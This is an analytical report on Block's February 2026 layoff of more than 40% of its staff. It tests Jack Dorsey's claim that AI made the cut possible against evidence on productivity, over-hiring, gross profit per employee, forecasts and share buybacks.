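| Forecast | Most companies will make similar changes within a year | Shareholder letter | None |
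| Forecast | Gross profit of $12.20 billion and adjusted operating income of $3.20 billion in 2026 | Guidance pages of the shareholder letter | Past results and a general account of Block's plans |
| Promise | Severance, same-day notice, time to say goodbye | Staff email | Specific terms that employees could check |
| Promise | Block will decide, release products and learn faster | Shareholder letter | No target or date |

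The results support Dorsey's statement that Block was not in trouble. The company made $485 million of operating income in the fourth quarter, compared with $13 million a year earlier, and Cash App's monthly users rose from 57 million to 59 million.

But the financial results are weak evidence for Dorsey's central claim, because Block achieved them with more than 10,000 people. They show that Block could afford the severance, but not whether 6,000 people could do as well. Block's workforce had already shrunk by about a tenth during 2025 while gross profit grew, which is some evidence that the company had more people than it needed. However, this does not show that AI was the reason, and a further cut of two fifths is much larger.

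Neither text compares how much similar teams produced with and without the tools, or lists kinds of work that employees no longer had to do, which would have been better evidence. The shareholder letter mentions more than 150 upgrades that Cash App presented in the autumn, but gives no number for earlier years. It attributes an 8% fall in fourth-quarter spending on product development to lower software and cloud costs. Dorsey did not use Weber's November figure for the hours saved. Tech Brew rightly remarked the next day that Block had offered few details of how AI was replacing 4,000 roles. Dorsey and Ahuja gave some productivity figures elsewhere, but employees and shareholders who read only the two texts had to take the main claim on trust.

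The financial guidance is the easiest forecast to test. Block raised its expected gross profit growth for 2026 from 17% to 18% and predicted that adjusted operating income would rise by 54%. It expected the smaller workforce to noticeably increase profit starting in the second quarter and to have its full effect in the second half of the year. Much of the extra profit would come from paying fewer salaries.

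Malik calculated from the guidance that each remaining employee would have to produce 2.6 times as much as in 2025, and found this hard to believe. His ratio appears to be adjusted operating income per employee, which rises when Block pays fewer salaries, even if nobody produces more. Gross profit is the better measure of output here, and 6,000 employees would bring in a little over $2 million of it each, about twice the 2025 figure. That would still be a remarkable increase for one year, though growth in lending could account for part of it.

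Dorsey's promises to departing employees were the most exact statements in either text, while those about the future company were much vaguer. If Block released more products in 2026, he could count that as success, but he gave no number by which anyone could judge the result a failure.

### The reason in the regulatory filing

Block gave a third, much drier account the same day in a Form 8-K to the securities regulator. Its chief legal officer, Chrysty Esperanza, signed the form. The section on the layoffs doesn't mention AI. It describes the plan as "designed to better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities", gives the reduction as more than 40% and estimates the restructuring charges. Block expected the work to be substantially complete by the end of June.

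In the form's own text, Block mentions AI once, in a passage warning that results may differ from expectations. The passage lists risks related to the "expected benefits" of AI tools to Block's employees, customers, pace of innovation and business. Block does not give AI as the reason for the plan in the form's own text.

Block attached the shareholder letter to the form as an exhibit, so the regulator did receive Dorsey's explanation. But Block "furnished" the letter rather than "filing" it. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents, but not in furnished ones, though the general rules against securities fraud still apply to both. Block filed the short statement about aligning structure with strategy and furnished the claim that AI had changed what it means to run a company.

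Companies routinely furnish their quarterly results this way, and lawyers like to describe layoffs in language that commits the company to as little as possible, so this may mean little. Block's wording is compatible with Dorsey's, since a company that had rebuilt its operations around AI might well say it was aligning its structure with its operating model. But a company that was correcting years of over-hiring or seeking higher profits could say the same, so the wording gives little help in deciding between these explanations.

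Dorsey told shareholders in the letter that Block was already seeing the change for itself. In the legal notice at the end, sixteen pages later, Block describes the expected benefits of AI tools as forward-looking statements, meaning expectations that may prove wrong, and lists the possibility of greater reliance on AI among the risks of the cut.

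## What evidence did Dorsey and the finance chief give that AI could do the work?

On the earnings call of 26 February 2026, Ahuja said that Block's engineers were each releasing over 40% more code into live products and systems than in September. Dorsey had given no such figure in either text. She also said that small teams with AI coding agents had finished engineering work in a fraction of the weeks it would once have taken.

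In these remarks, which Block published in full, Ahuja was more careful than Dorsey, who had just told the same listeners that a much smaller team could already do more and do it better. She said that some automation projects were almost fully rolled out while others were at an earlier stage. She called the results so far "encouraging" and said the long-term effect would "depend on thoughtful implementation at scale". She did not name the unfinished projects. If they covered jobs that Block was about to cut, the company was counting on automation it did not yet have.

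Ahuja gave her most concrete example in March, when she told Estrada about a risk underwriting model, a program that estimates how likely someone is to repay so that a lender can decide whether to lend and how much. Such a model had previously taken Block a full quarter to build, and a team had now built one in a fraction of that time. Ahuja said this gave Block's leaders confidence that smaller teams could handle "really meaningful bodies of work". Block (2026), summarising her talk at a Morgan Stanley conference the same week, added that the model was for a buy-now-pay-later product and took two days to build.

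Part of this improvement is easy to believe. Building an underwriting model means collecting records of past loans, cleaning the data, choosing which facts about a borrower to use, training the model and testing it on loans it has not seen. Much of that is programming with an objective check at the end, which is the kind of task goose's builders recommended giving it. But the quarter and the two days may not be comparable, because a three-month project often includes weeks of waiting for data, approvals or colleagues. Ahuja did not say how many people worked on either version, or whether the two days included checking that the model complied with lending law.

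She also did not say how well the model worked. A lender finds that out when the loans fall due, which takes only weeks for buy now, pay later loans. With Block's losses already above $1.3 billion a year, a slightly worse model could easily cost more than Block saved by building it quickly.

The claims became broader as other people repeated them. Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026) applied a claim about one model to risk models in general, reporting that the time needed to build them had fallen from 90 days to 2. Like Estrada's article, it also described the 40% as a rise in "developer productivity". On the call, Ahuja had made the narrower claim that it was an increase in code.

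Block's CFO, Amrita Ahuja, defended the decision again on 24 March at a Wall Street Journal event for finance chiefs. Observer's *Block CFO Amrita Ahuja Defends Jack Dorsey’s A.I.-Driven Layoffs* reports her saying that Block had by then built enough uses for AI to be confident in the AI's work. *Block CFO Defends Job Cuts Due to AI Adaptation* (Morgan, 2026) quotes her on an "inevitability around productivity gains". She said Block could reinvest those gains in AI infrastructure and in tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge for language models. Some of the money saved on salaries could therefore go to AI tools, a cost that code per engineer leaves out.

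### Why now?

Ahuja called the cut the result of a "two-year journey". That may explain why Block was ready to make the cut, but not why it did so in February. Three months earlier, its leaders had described a different plan. At the investor day on 19 November 2025, an analyst asked how goose and the other tools would affect the number of people Block needed. According to Block, Ahuja replied that automation would let the current employees deliver more, and that gross profit could grow by a mid-teens percentage "without meaningful personnel investments". This implied that the workforce would stay about the same size while the business grew. Dorsey told the same audience that "all the structural stuff is more or less done now".

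Dorsey attributes the change to AI models becoming far more capable in December. On the *Long Strange Trip* podcast, in Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey*, he said the models had been good at prototypes and brand-new projects, and that month became able to understand large, old codebases like Block's. He said made-up answers also stopped being much of a problem in coding, and the programs that let a model use tools, such as goose, suddenly matured. Block's leaders tried the tools over the holidays and were surprised. When they returned, they all agreed that they would not build the company the same way again.

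This account fits what Prasanna, the technology chief, had said in 2025 about AI's trouble with Block's older code. If the new models could handle that code, they could help with a much larger share of Block's engineering. In a talk for the investment firm a16z, Owen Jennings, the executive in charge of product operations and customer support, also dated the change to late November and the first week of December. Chiang's blog post *Coexisting with AI* has a transcript of the talk.

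It is unclear which models they meant. Jennings named Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, and Burleigh (2026), in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*, wrote that Block's leaders had tried models like these over the holidays. They cannot have tried those two, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. At the investor day, Jennings had mentioned GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples of current models. Between then and the holidays, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and a version of it for programming a week later. Dorsey probably meant some of these, and Opus 4.5 fits Jennings's dates best.

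The mistake only slightly weakens the argument. Dorsey said Block went from exploring the idea to carrying it out in under three weeks. Counting back from 26 February, that puts the start at about the time the two February models came out, so Jennings may have merged two steps. He also said the executives had spent the first quarter discussing what the new tools meant. Both statements can be true if they talked in general terms in January and began planning actual numbers in February.

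On that timeline, Block's leaders had used the December models for about two months and the February ones for about three weeks. Good engineers can tell within weeks that a tool is much better than the last one, but it takes longer to find out whether a payments company can run with two fifths fewer people.

#### The gap between the models and their use

Dorsey thought the models were already good enough and that companies had fallen behind in applying them. He said on the podcast that most of the industry treated AI as an assistant added to the existing organisation, when companies should rebuild themselves around it. He did not see this as mainly a question of productivity. He was less sure the technology was ready for one part of his plan, a system to predict what customers and the company would do next, which he called "very much a research bet".

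If he was right about the gap, Block could expect large gains from closing it but had not yet made them when it dismissed the employees. Ahuja acknowledged to Estrada that the remaining employees would have to take on more work in the near term. They would have had less to take on if AI had already taken over their former colleagues' work.

### How Block chose the size of the cut

Ahuja said that leaders across the company had built their own plans around three principles, and that nobody had set a percentage from above. The principles address the same issues as Dorsey's three questions about minimum staffing. Jennings described what happened next in some departments.

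| Subject | Dorsey's question | Ahuja's principle | What Jennings said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | How few people could keep them running all the time? | Protect the resilience and trustworthiness of Block's platforms | An outage was the worst case and "not acceptable at all" |
| Regulation | How few could keep Block fully compliant? | Maintain compliance and risk capabilities | Block left the compliance team almost untouched |
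| Growth | How few could meet commitments to investors and rebuild Block around AI? | Keep the ability to deliver new products that bring growth | Product development took much larger cuts than outbound sales or account management |

Dorsey and Jennings both described the percentage as a result of the planning. Dorsey said of the three questions that "that's roughly the number that we got to", and Jennings denied that Block had started with a target. Ahuja said there would be no hard cap on headcount afterwards, unlike in 2023, and that she expected to hire more salespeople and AI engineers.

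Dorsey's and Ahuja's accounts agree less on who did the planning. Ahuja referred to "leaders across the company", which sounds like a lot of managers, but Dorsey said he had kept the group very tight. Botha, the Block director who joined Dorsey on the podcast, said that Dorsey had sent the board a detailed note and that parts of the plan changed after directors and managers commented. Perhaps a few senior executives each planned their own area. They could then have started from the work to be done, as Ahuja said, but without involving the people who did it. Secrecy probably made that unavoidable, but it also meant that executives were judging how far AI could replace work they did not do themselves.

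A manager told to protect compliance will keep some spare capacity that a manager told to find the minimum would cut. In compliance, Block seems to have followed Ahuja's version and asked what to protect. Jennings said it left the team and its technology staff alone "even if the tools are there", to avoid any risk. Block therefore probably never worked out the minimum there, which Dorsey had asked for in his second question. In product development it seems to have come much closer to his approach.

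The planners had no target for job cuts, but they did have a financial target, the growth in Dorsey's third question. The number of people needed to deliver that growth does not necessarily show how much work AI can do. Ahuja had said at the investor day that growth would depend more on products Block had already launched, such as the Borrow loans, in 2026 than in later years. Block might therefore meet its target for a year with many fewer engineers, whether or not AI had taken over their work.

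Dorsey said Block had built in some buffer in case it made mistakes, "which we did". Burleigh took the buffer to mean extra headcount, which would at least partly explain the "flexibility" Dorsey had mentioned in the staff email.

### Does 40% more code justify a 40% cut?

If each engineer produces 40% more, a company can get the same total output from about 71% of its engineers (1 divided by 1.4), which would justify cutting only 29% of them. Block's cut from 10,205 employees to just under 6,000, a reduction of more than 40%, would require each remaining person to produce about 70% more to keep total output the same. The increase would have to be even higher in product development, where Jennings said the cuts were much larger.

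Ahuja's figure alone does not support a cut of this size, even if it is accurate. Block could make up the difference by dropping projects, which is part of what Dorsey meant by "extreme focus", and it could expect the tools to keep improving.

Jennings made the much bolder claim that one or two engineers with the new tools could be 10, 20 or even 100 times more productive. If most of Block's engineers had become ten times more productive in December, the average amount of code would have risen by far more than 40%, so he was presumably thinking of the best users on the most suitable tasks.

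He also said that three people might now build what a team of 14 would have built before, which would require each to produce nearly five times as much. In the talk, he was describing how Block planned its staffing, but a16z stated on its page about the episode that teams were already achieving this.

#### What the figure leaves out

Production code is a better measure than some others because it excludes abandoned experiments, and at most companies a change has to pass tests and a colleague's review before it goes live. But Ahuja did not explain whether Block was counting lines of code, separate changes or something else. An engineer can increase the number of lines or changes without giving customers anything more. Language models often write longer code than a careful programmer would. An agent may also split one change into five, or release a faulty feature and later a repair, and both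 releases would count.

Dividing by the number of engineers can also make the figure misleading. According to Chiang's account of Jennings's talk, designers and product managers at Block had begun to submit code. If Block counts their code but divides the total only by the number of engineers, the figure rises even if no engineer has done more. It would also rise if Block dismissed engineers who wrote less code than average, some of whom may have been reviewing other people's work or keeping old systems running.

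The new promotion criteria and the February performance reviews also gave Block's engineers a reason to produce more visible output. There is no evidence that anyone padded their code, and much of the increase is probably real, but output is a less reliable measure when engineers believe their jobs may depend on it.

Block had reported a different measure in November. Weber, the head of engineering, said the median number of code changes an engineer made each week had risen by 30%, and that AI had helped write more than 90% of submissions. A median is a sensible choice because a few people running a dozen agents each can't move it much. Ahuja did not say whether her figure was a median or an average, so readers can't combine the two figures into a longer trend.

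The starting point also fits poorly with Dorsey's account. Ahuja measured from September, about three months before the models that Dorsey said had changed everything. Some of the increase probably came before December, when Block was still planning to grow with the staff it had. Monthly figures, which Block must have had, would have been much better evidence for "why now" than a single total, because they would have shown whether output jumped when the new models arrived.

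Dorsey also said that AI tools now build about 80% of what Block needs, but that the last 20% depends on people's creativity, taste and judgement. That human work limits the gain from faster coding. Suppose a feature takes an engineer five days, two writing code and three deciding what to build, checking it and agreeing it with others. If AI halves the coding time, the feature takes four days, and the engineer finishes only 25% more features.

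#### What studies of developers have found

Faros AI (2025), which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed records from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams for *The AI Productivity Paradox*. Developers in teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) but completed only 21% more tasks. The time spent reviewing changes rose by 91%, which suggests that some of the work had moved from writing code to checking it. The study compared teams and was not an experiment, so the heavy users may have differed in other ways. If the same ratio applied at Block, 40% more code would mean about 9% more finished tasks, though there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio.

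METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran an experiment on a much smaller group, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

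The slowdown in the METR study is weak evidence about Block in 2026, because the developers mostly used models from late 2024 and early 2025. Although they were experts on their own code, the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That mistake is more relevant to Block, because its figures for hours saved rested partly on engineers' own estimates.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first study now needed about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers needed about 4% less. METR thought these numbers probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most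 wanted AI's help with.

This partly supports Dorsey. The tools had clearly improved within a year, and people who used them did not want to give them up. But spending 18% less time per task lets people do only about 22% more tasks in the same time, far below the 70% increase Block needed. The experiment began well before the December models came out, and the gain from those was probably larger. Dorsey may well have been right that AI was making workers more productive and still have had little measured evidence for the size of the cut.

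### Support, risk and legal work

Coding suits AI unusually well because a program can often be tested at once and corrected before any customer sees it. Most office work cannot be tested this way. Estrada (2026), in *How Block’s CFO became convinced the company needed only 60%*, a newsletter about her interview with Ahuja, cited research highlighted by the MIT Sloan School of Management on highly skilled workers who used generative AI. Their performance improved by roughly 40% on tasks that suited the technology and could get worse on tasks that did not. So a gain in engineering is not a good guide to other departments, and Block needed separate evidence for each.

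Block's best evidence was for customer support. Weber said in November that AI handled 65% of Cash App support cases, and by March 75% of customer service interactions were automated, according to Quartr's summary of a talk by Ahuja. If the two figures count the same thing, the share left to people fell from 35% to 25% in about three and a half months. With a constant number of cases, people would be handling over a quarter fewer. These figures come closer to showing AI doing the work than anything Ahuja said about code in her opening remarks on 26 February, when she did not mention support.

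The number of jobs this could replace is still uncertain. "Handled" may mean that AI solved the customer's problem, or only that it answered first. AI also probably takes the easy cases, such as a forgotten password, and leaves staff with the slow ones, such as a disputed payment or a stolen account. The figures cover only Cash App. Block was still planning to extend the automation to Square, whose sellers may need help with card readers and tills as well as an app.

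Sales was at an earlier stage. Molnar, who runs it, estimated at the investor day that salespeople still spent about half their time on administration. Jennings said a team of developers was trying to cut this to 30%, then 20%, then 10%. In February, Block made only small cuts in outbound sales and account management, so it was evidently not counting on having solved the problem by then.

The underwriting model is a good example of faster engineering in risk work, but building models is only part of the job. People at a lender also decide how much loss to accept, investigate suspicious payments and explain their decisions to regulators. Ahuja gave no figures for how much of that AI could do. There were no figures for legal work either, although Weber said that legal staff used goose every day. Jennings said that the team of regulatory lawyers looked much as it had in January. The lack of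 evidence matters less in legal and compliance work, where Block kept most of the people Jennings described.

The lack of evidence matters more for employees in departments such as marketing, finance and human resources. Neither Dorsey nor Ahuja gave a measurement of what AI could do in those jobs. The closest was Weber's figure of 25% of manual hours saved, which Block never broke down by department.

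## Was AI the reason, or were over-hiring and profit?

Dorsey and Ahuja offered little evidence from outside engineering and customer support, and many people who followed Block doubted that AI was the real reason for the February cut. Some thought the company had hired far too many people during the pandemic and was still cutting the excess. Others thought management simply wanted higher profit and a higher share price.

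AI and over-hiring are competing explanations for why Block could do without more than 4,000 people, though both can be partly true. AI may have taken over some of their work, or Block may never have had enough useful work for them. Profit explains why management would want to cut their jobs, whether the surplus came from AI or over-hiring.

### The accusation of AI washing

AI washing means attributing a decision to AI when the company made it for other reasons. It is tempting because it lets a chief executive sound far-sighted about how AI has changed companies, instead of careless for hiring thousands of people by mistake. Calcalist's *AI washing*, which uses Block as its example, describes companies blaming AI for layoffs that they might otherwise have to attribute to tight budgets or bad management. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026)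 describes both this cynicism and the fear that AI will destroy jobs faster than any earlier technology.

Malik noted that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called the pattern AI washing. Altman sells AI, so he has little reason to play down what it can do, though he may not want people to blame it for their lost jobs.

Some research also supported the suspicion. Angelo (2026), in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, cited a January report by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which found that many layoffs that chief executives attributed to AI were really corrections of past over-hiring. He also cited a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that AI had not yet had any major impact on their companies' operations.

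These findings are a good reason to ask for evidence when a company blames AI, but they are weak evidence about Block. Oxford Economics published before the February cut, and Block had pushed AI much harder than most firms. The findings may also have been going out of date. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI, told Angelo that AI's effect on jobs had been ambiguous in 2025 but the technology had advanced rapidly in the previous few months. He thought Block might be the start of a trend.

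Blaming AI also has drawbacks for a company. Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management, whom Kurtenbach quoted, observed that some other large employers had played down the link between AI and their layoffs, but Block had not. An executive who announces that software can do his employees' jobs will anger the people who remain and worry those he wants to hire. Dorsey is unlikely to have chosen this explanation to please his staff, but investors were more likely to welcome it.

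Dorsey may also have sincerely believed his explanation but overestimated how much other work AI would transform. Aaron Zamost, who was head of communications at Dorsey's company from 2015 to 2020, according to Gizmodo, wrote about the cut in a New York Times essay. beSpacific's *I Worked for Block. Its AI Job Cuts Aren’t What They Seem* reproduces a long extract. Zamost wrote that Dorsey reads early signals and then commits fully, as he did with bitcoin and with closing Block's offices ahead of other companies at the start of the pandemic. He thought engineers who run companies see coding tools improve and conclude too quickly that AI will transform all other work.

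Zamost also pointed to the pressure on established technology companies to prove their AI credentials, an explanation closer to AI washing. He did not claim to know the answer, and he thought Block did not know either.

### The case for over-hiring

Will Slaughter made the simplest case for over-hiring in a post on X, which VentureBeat quoted. He wrote that Block had grown from 3,900 employees in December 2019 to 12,500 in December 2022, and that undoing less than half of an "insane COVID overhiring binge" reflected Dorsey's incompetence as a manager more than any threat from AI. His arithmetic is right for the February cut, which removed about 4,200 jobs after Block had added 8,600. Together with earlier cuts, it brought Block down to 6,000 employees, reversing about three quarters of the increase.

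The entrepreneur Marcelo Lima, whom VentureBeat also quoted, called Block "massively bloated for years" and compared it with Twitter, which Dorsey used to run. Elon Musk cut 80% of Twitter's staff within five months of buying it, before AI coding agents existed, and Lima thought the product got better, though many users would disagree. The service kept running, so a technology company can survive a cut twice as deep as Block's without AI. However, Block has to collect loans and police money transfers, which Twitter did not, and a failure could leave its customers unable to pay their rent.

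Zamost, who left Block in 2020, before most of the hiring, blamed the tripling of its workforce on turf wars between executives, which had led to duplicate teams across the company. Former colleagues told him that Block had now shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles, which he described as "standard prioritization and cost management". His evidence about 2026 is second-hand, but it is still useful because AI is not an obvious replacement for people who negotiate with governments. Those jobs were probably a small part of the 4,000, though, and the reason for the large cuts in product development is less clear.

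#### Dorsey's reply

Dorsey answered Slaughter on X the same night. He admitted that "yes we over-hired during covid" and blamed himself for building separate structures for Square and Cash App instead of one. But he said Block had corrected this in mid-2024. He also said Slaughter had overlooked both the complexity Block had taken on through lending, banking and buy now, pay later, and the company's new target of more than $2 million of gross profit per person. He insisted Block was an efficient company, "better than most".

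Malik took Dorsey's reply as a confession that discredited the whole AI explanation. The Decoder similarly argued that the over-hiring, the duplicate structures and the 2023 cap on headcount all predated the AI push. Neither fully addresses Dorsey's statement that the mistake was real but he had already fixed it.

Dorsey may have fixed the over-hiring in the sense that the July 2024 reorganisation probably made surplus jobs much easier to find. Block is much less likely to have removed all of those jobs by February 2026, because the reorganisation came without job cuts and the company still listed reducing duplication among its aims in its annual report for 2025.

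Dorsey's point about complexity is partly fair, because a lender needs people that a card-reader company does not. But it explains why Block grew, and the argument is awkward for him because he has just dismissed two fifths of his staff while keeping all three of the businesses he named.

As recently as early February, analysts were also treating Block's layoffs as ordinary cost-cutting. When news of the performance-review cuts came out, David Koning of the investment bank Baird estimated that they would affect 1,100 to 1,150 people and assumed that new hiring would offset at least part of the savings. Payments Dive reported that analysts saw the cuts as a way to reduce overheads and stay under the 12,000-person cap. The cap cannot have mattered much, since Block was already almost 1,800 people below it.

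#### Was Block less efficient than its competitors?

Malik compared Block with PayPal and Adyen, a Dutch payments company. In 2025 Block kept 16 cents of each dollar of gross profit as operating income, while PayPal kept 41 cents and Adyen 53. Block made about $167,000 of operating income per employee, compared with $269,000 at PayPal and $281,000 at Adyen. He concluded that Block was by far the least efficient of the three and blamed its management.

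His figures show that Block was less profitable, but not that it had too many people. Gross profit per employee, calculated from those figures, was about $1 million at Block, $660,000 at PayPal and $530,000 at Adyen, so Block needed fewer people than either competitor for each dollar of gross profit. This is still true after subtracting Block's $1.34 billion of losses on loans, fraud and disputed payments, which leaves about $880,000 per employee. Its weaker profit must have come from higher spending per person or from other costs, such as marketing and those losses.

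In September 2025, Block held a company party that cost $68.1 million, with Jay-Z among the performers. Malik estimated that this would have paid about 200 employees for a year. The party reflects badly on the financial discipline of a company that dismissed 4,000 people five months later, but it shows little about how many of those people Block needed.

The comparison gives some support to Dorsey's claim of "better than most", at least on the measure he prefers. It does not rule out a large surplus of staff, because the three companies do different kinds of business and lending can bring in a lot of gross profit with few people.

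### Gross profit per employee

Ahuja disagreed with those who saw AI as a label for ordinary over-hiring. "I don't think this is about bloat," she said, and she pointed Estrada to the data. By her figures, Block made about $500,000 of gross profit per employee in 2019, and the number stayed about the same while the company grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its forecast.

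Dorsey wrote that the figure had stayed flat at around $500,000 "from 2019 until 2024", but Ahuja's figure had risen 50% by 2024. The two accounts agree if Dorsey meant until the start of 2024.

The doubling of gross profit per employee planned for 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems. Block made $10.36 billion of gross profit in 2025 and had 10,205 employees at the end of the year, or $1.02 million per employee. With 6,000 employees, the $12.20 billion forecast for 2026 would be $2.03 million per employee. The table shows how much of the increase comes from growth and how much from having fewer people.

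| Gross profit | With 10,205 employees | With 6,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 result: $10.36 billion | $1.02 million each | $1.73 million each |
| 2026 forecast: $12.20 billion | $1.20 million each | $2.03 million each |

Growth multiplies gross profit per employee by 1.18 and the smaller workforce multiplies it by 1.70, for a combined factor of 2.0. Most of the planned improvement therefore comes from the layoff itself. Even without AI or any growth, the same layoff would have raised gross profit per employee to $1.73 million, as long as customers kept paying.

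Customers would probably have kept paying for some time, because a café that takes cards on a Square till pays Square's fees whether or not the engineers who designed the till still work there. If a company has cut too deeply, the damage tends to come later, when products fall behind or systems start to fail. Gross profit per employee rises immediately, so it is a poor warning sign of that damage.

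The target is a forecast divided by a headcount that management chose, so it cannot show that AI made anyone more productive. Reaching the target would be more informative, because it would mean that Block had not needed the other 4,000 people to earn that year's gross profit. But one would expect that result whether AI had taken over their work or they had never had enough to do. Replacing some employees with contractors would also raise the figure.

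#### What does the earlier rise show?

The increase in gross profit per employee before 2026 is better evidence, because Block had already achieved it. Estrada (2026) wrote in *Why Block's COO is tracking 'gross profit per employee'* that the figure began to climb as AI tools became more embedded in the company's work. She cautioned that market conditions, new products and cost control also affect it.

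The rise in Block's gross profit per employee fits the timing of its AI use rather poorly. Starting from the 13,000 employees Block had in September 2023, gross profit per employee rose by about 35% in 2024 and about 30% in 2025. The larger rise came in 2024, when goose was still in internal development and few employees used it seriously before the autumn. Gross profit grew by about 18% that year, and the workforce shrank by about an eighth, mainly because Dorsey had decided in 2023 that Block was too big. AI could have contributed much more in 2025, but gross profit per employee rose no faster than in 2024.

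Much of the growth in 2025 also came from lending. The quarterly figures in Block's shareholder letter imply that Financial Solutions, which includes loans and other services such as instant transfers, accounted for roughly $900 million of that year's $1.47 billion increase in gross profit. Such growth needs few extra employees. Gross profit per employee rose 30% in 2025, but only about 24% after subtracting losses from loans, fraud and disputes. AI may have helped Block build and run the loan business, but neither Ahuja nor Dorsey estimated how much.

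Ahuja's strongest point is that gross profit per employee did not fall between 2019 and 2023, as it should have if Block had been hiring large numbers of people who did nothing useful. The company roughly tripled its staff in that period, and its gross profit grew at least as fast. This is hard to reconcile with Dorsey's statement to employees in November 2023 that the growth of the company had "far outpaced" the growth of the business. He may have been comparing the hiring with something other than gross profit, or looking at a shorter period.

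But gross profit per employee ought to rise as a software company grows, because once it has written a payments app, each new customer should take far less work to serve than the early ones did. Block's figure stayed flat, and since US prices rose by roughly a fifth between 2019 and 2023, it fell after inflation. Block may well have hired too many people and concealed it by growing quickly.

Block's record before 2026 therefore shows that the company could grow with fewer people, an important point that some critics overlook, but it does not show why the company could do so.

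### Not in trouble, but still after profit

"We're not making this decision because we're in trouble," Dorsey told employees, and the accounts support him. Block was already profitable, but it still wanted to increase its profit. In the guidance pages of the shareholder letter, it said it expected the decision to "further improve our operating leverage over time", meaning that profit would grow faster than sales because costs would grow more slowly. In Block's *Earnings Call Transcript*, Ahuja describes the cut as "a deliberate choice about Block's next phase of growth".

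The change in Block's forecasts shows how much profit was at stake. Block gave forecasts for 2026 at its investor day in November 2025 (Newsio, 2025) and replaced them on the day of the cut.

| Forecast for 2026 | November 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $11.98 billion | $12.20 billion | up $220 million |
| Adjusted operating income | $2.70 billion | $3.20 billion | up $500 million |
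| Costs implied by the two | $9.28 billion | $9.00 billion | down $280 million |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $3.20 | $3.66 | up $0.46 |

Block raised its forecast for adjusted operating income by more than twice as much as its forecast for gross profit. Most of the increase in the gross profit forecast came from a stronger 2025, not from the cut. Block ended the year better than it had expected in November, and applying November's 17% growth rate to the actual result gives about $12.12 billion, which accounts for about $140 million of the extra $220 million. With two fifths fewer people, Block expected slightly more gross profit than it had planned and much more adjusted operating income.

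#### What the cut cost and what it would save

Block expected charges of $450 million to $500 million, mostly for severance, notice periods and benefits, and partly for shares. It had recorded about $495 million by the end of September, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the third-quarter results.

The charge also allows a rough estimate of the yearly savings. It comes to a little under $120,000 for each of the 4,200 people, and the package is worth somewhat less than half a year of normal pay and benefits, so a full year for all of them would cost about $1 billion. Malik's estimate that $68 million would pay 200 employees implies about $1.4 billion.

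Block would not keep all of these savings. It would have them for only part of 2026, and Payments Dive reported that Ahuja planned to spend more on senior AI engineers, sales and marketing, and AI infrastructure. Loan losses could also grow. This is probably why the forecasts imply costs only $280 million lower than in November.

Adjusted operating income leaves out the $495 million restructuring charge, which would cancel almost all of the extra $500 million that Block forecast for 2026. The financial reward would therefore have to come from 2027 onwards. Yet Payments Dive noted that Block raised its expectations only for 2026. In November the company had set a goal of $5.50 in adjusted earnings per share for 2028. Reaching this from $3.20 in 2026 would have required growth of 31% a year, and from $3.66 it would require 23%. If Block's leaders were sure that AI had permanently changed how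 much a small team could do, one might have expected them to raise the 2028 goal as well. They may just have been cautious, or meant to spend the savings on new products.

Replacing workers with AI also costs money. In *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether Or Not?* (Bersin, 2026), the personnel management analyst Josh Bersin estimated that an AI system replacing a $35,000-a-year outsourced customer support worker would cost $15,000 to $20,000 a year, before the expense of training, maintaining and supervising it. Bersin guessed that many of the lost jobs were in support, though Jennings's account points more to product development, where salaries are higher and heavy use of coding agents is also expensive. Shareholders would do better if Block had been overstaffed, because the company could cut unneeded jobs without paying for AI to replace them.

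#### Shares and buybacks

Block's management had reasons to care about the share price. The shares had fallen 72% in five years, by Malik's count, and Bloomberg Law linked the restructuring since 2024 to this performance. In November 2025 the board authorised the company to buy back up to $5 billion more of its own shares. A buyback reduces the number of shares, so each one represents a larger part of the profit.

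In the fourth quarter Block spent $790 million buying back 11.9 million of its shares, at an average of about $66 each, and it was authorized to spend another $5.3 billion. The $790 million was more than it would spend on laying off over 4,000 people. A company with so much to spend on its shares didn't need to cut jobs to stay solvent, though this doesn't prove that Block made the cut to pay for buybacks.

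Kurtenbach reported that Block's shares closed at $54.53 on 26 February, before the announcement, and rose to nearly $69 that evening. Finviz put the evening's gain at 23.5%. The shares lost some of that gain overnight and closed on Friday at $63.70, up 16.8%, according to Ballesteros (2026), in *Block Inc. (XYZ) Skyrockets 16.8% as Firm Lets Go of 4K Employees*. With a little over 600 million shares, Block had gained more than $5 billion in market value since the previous day's close.

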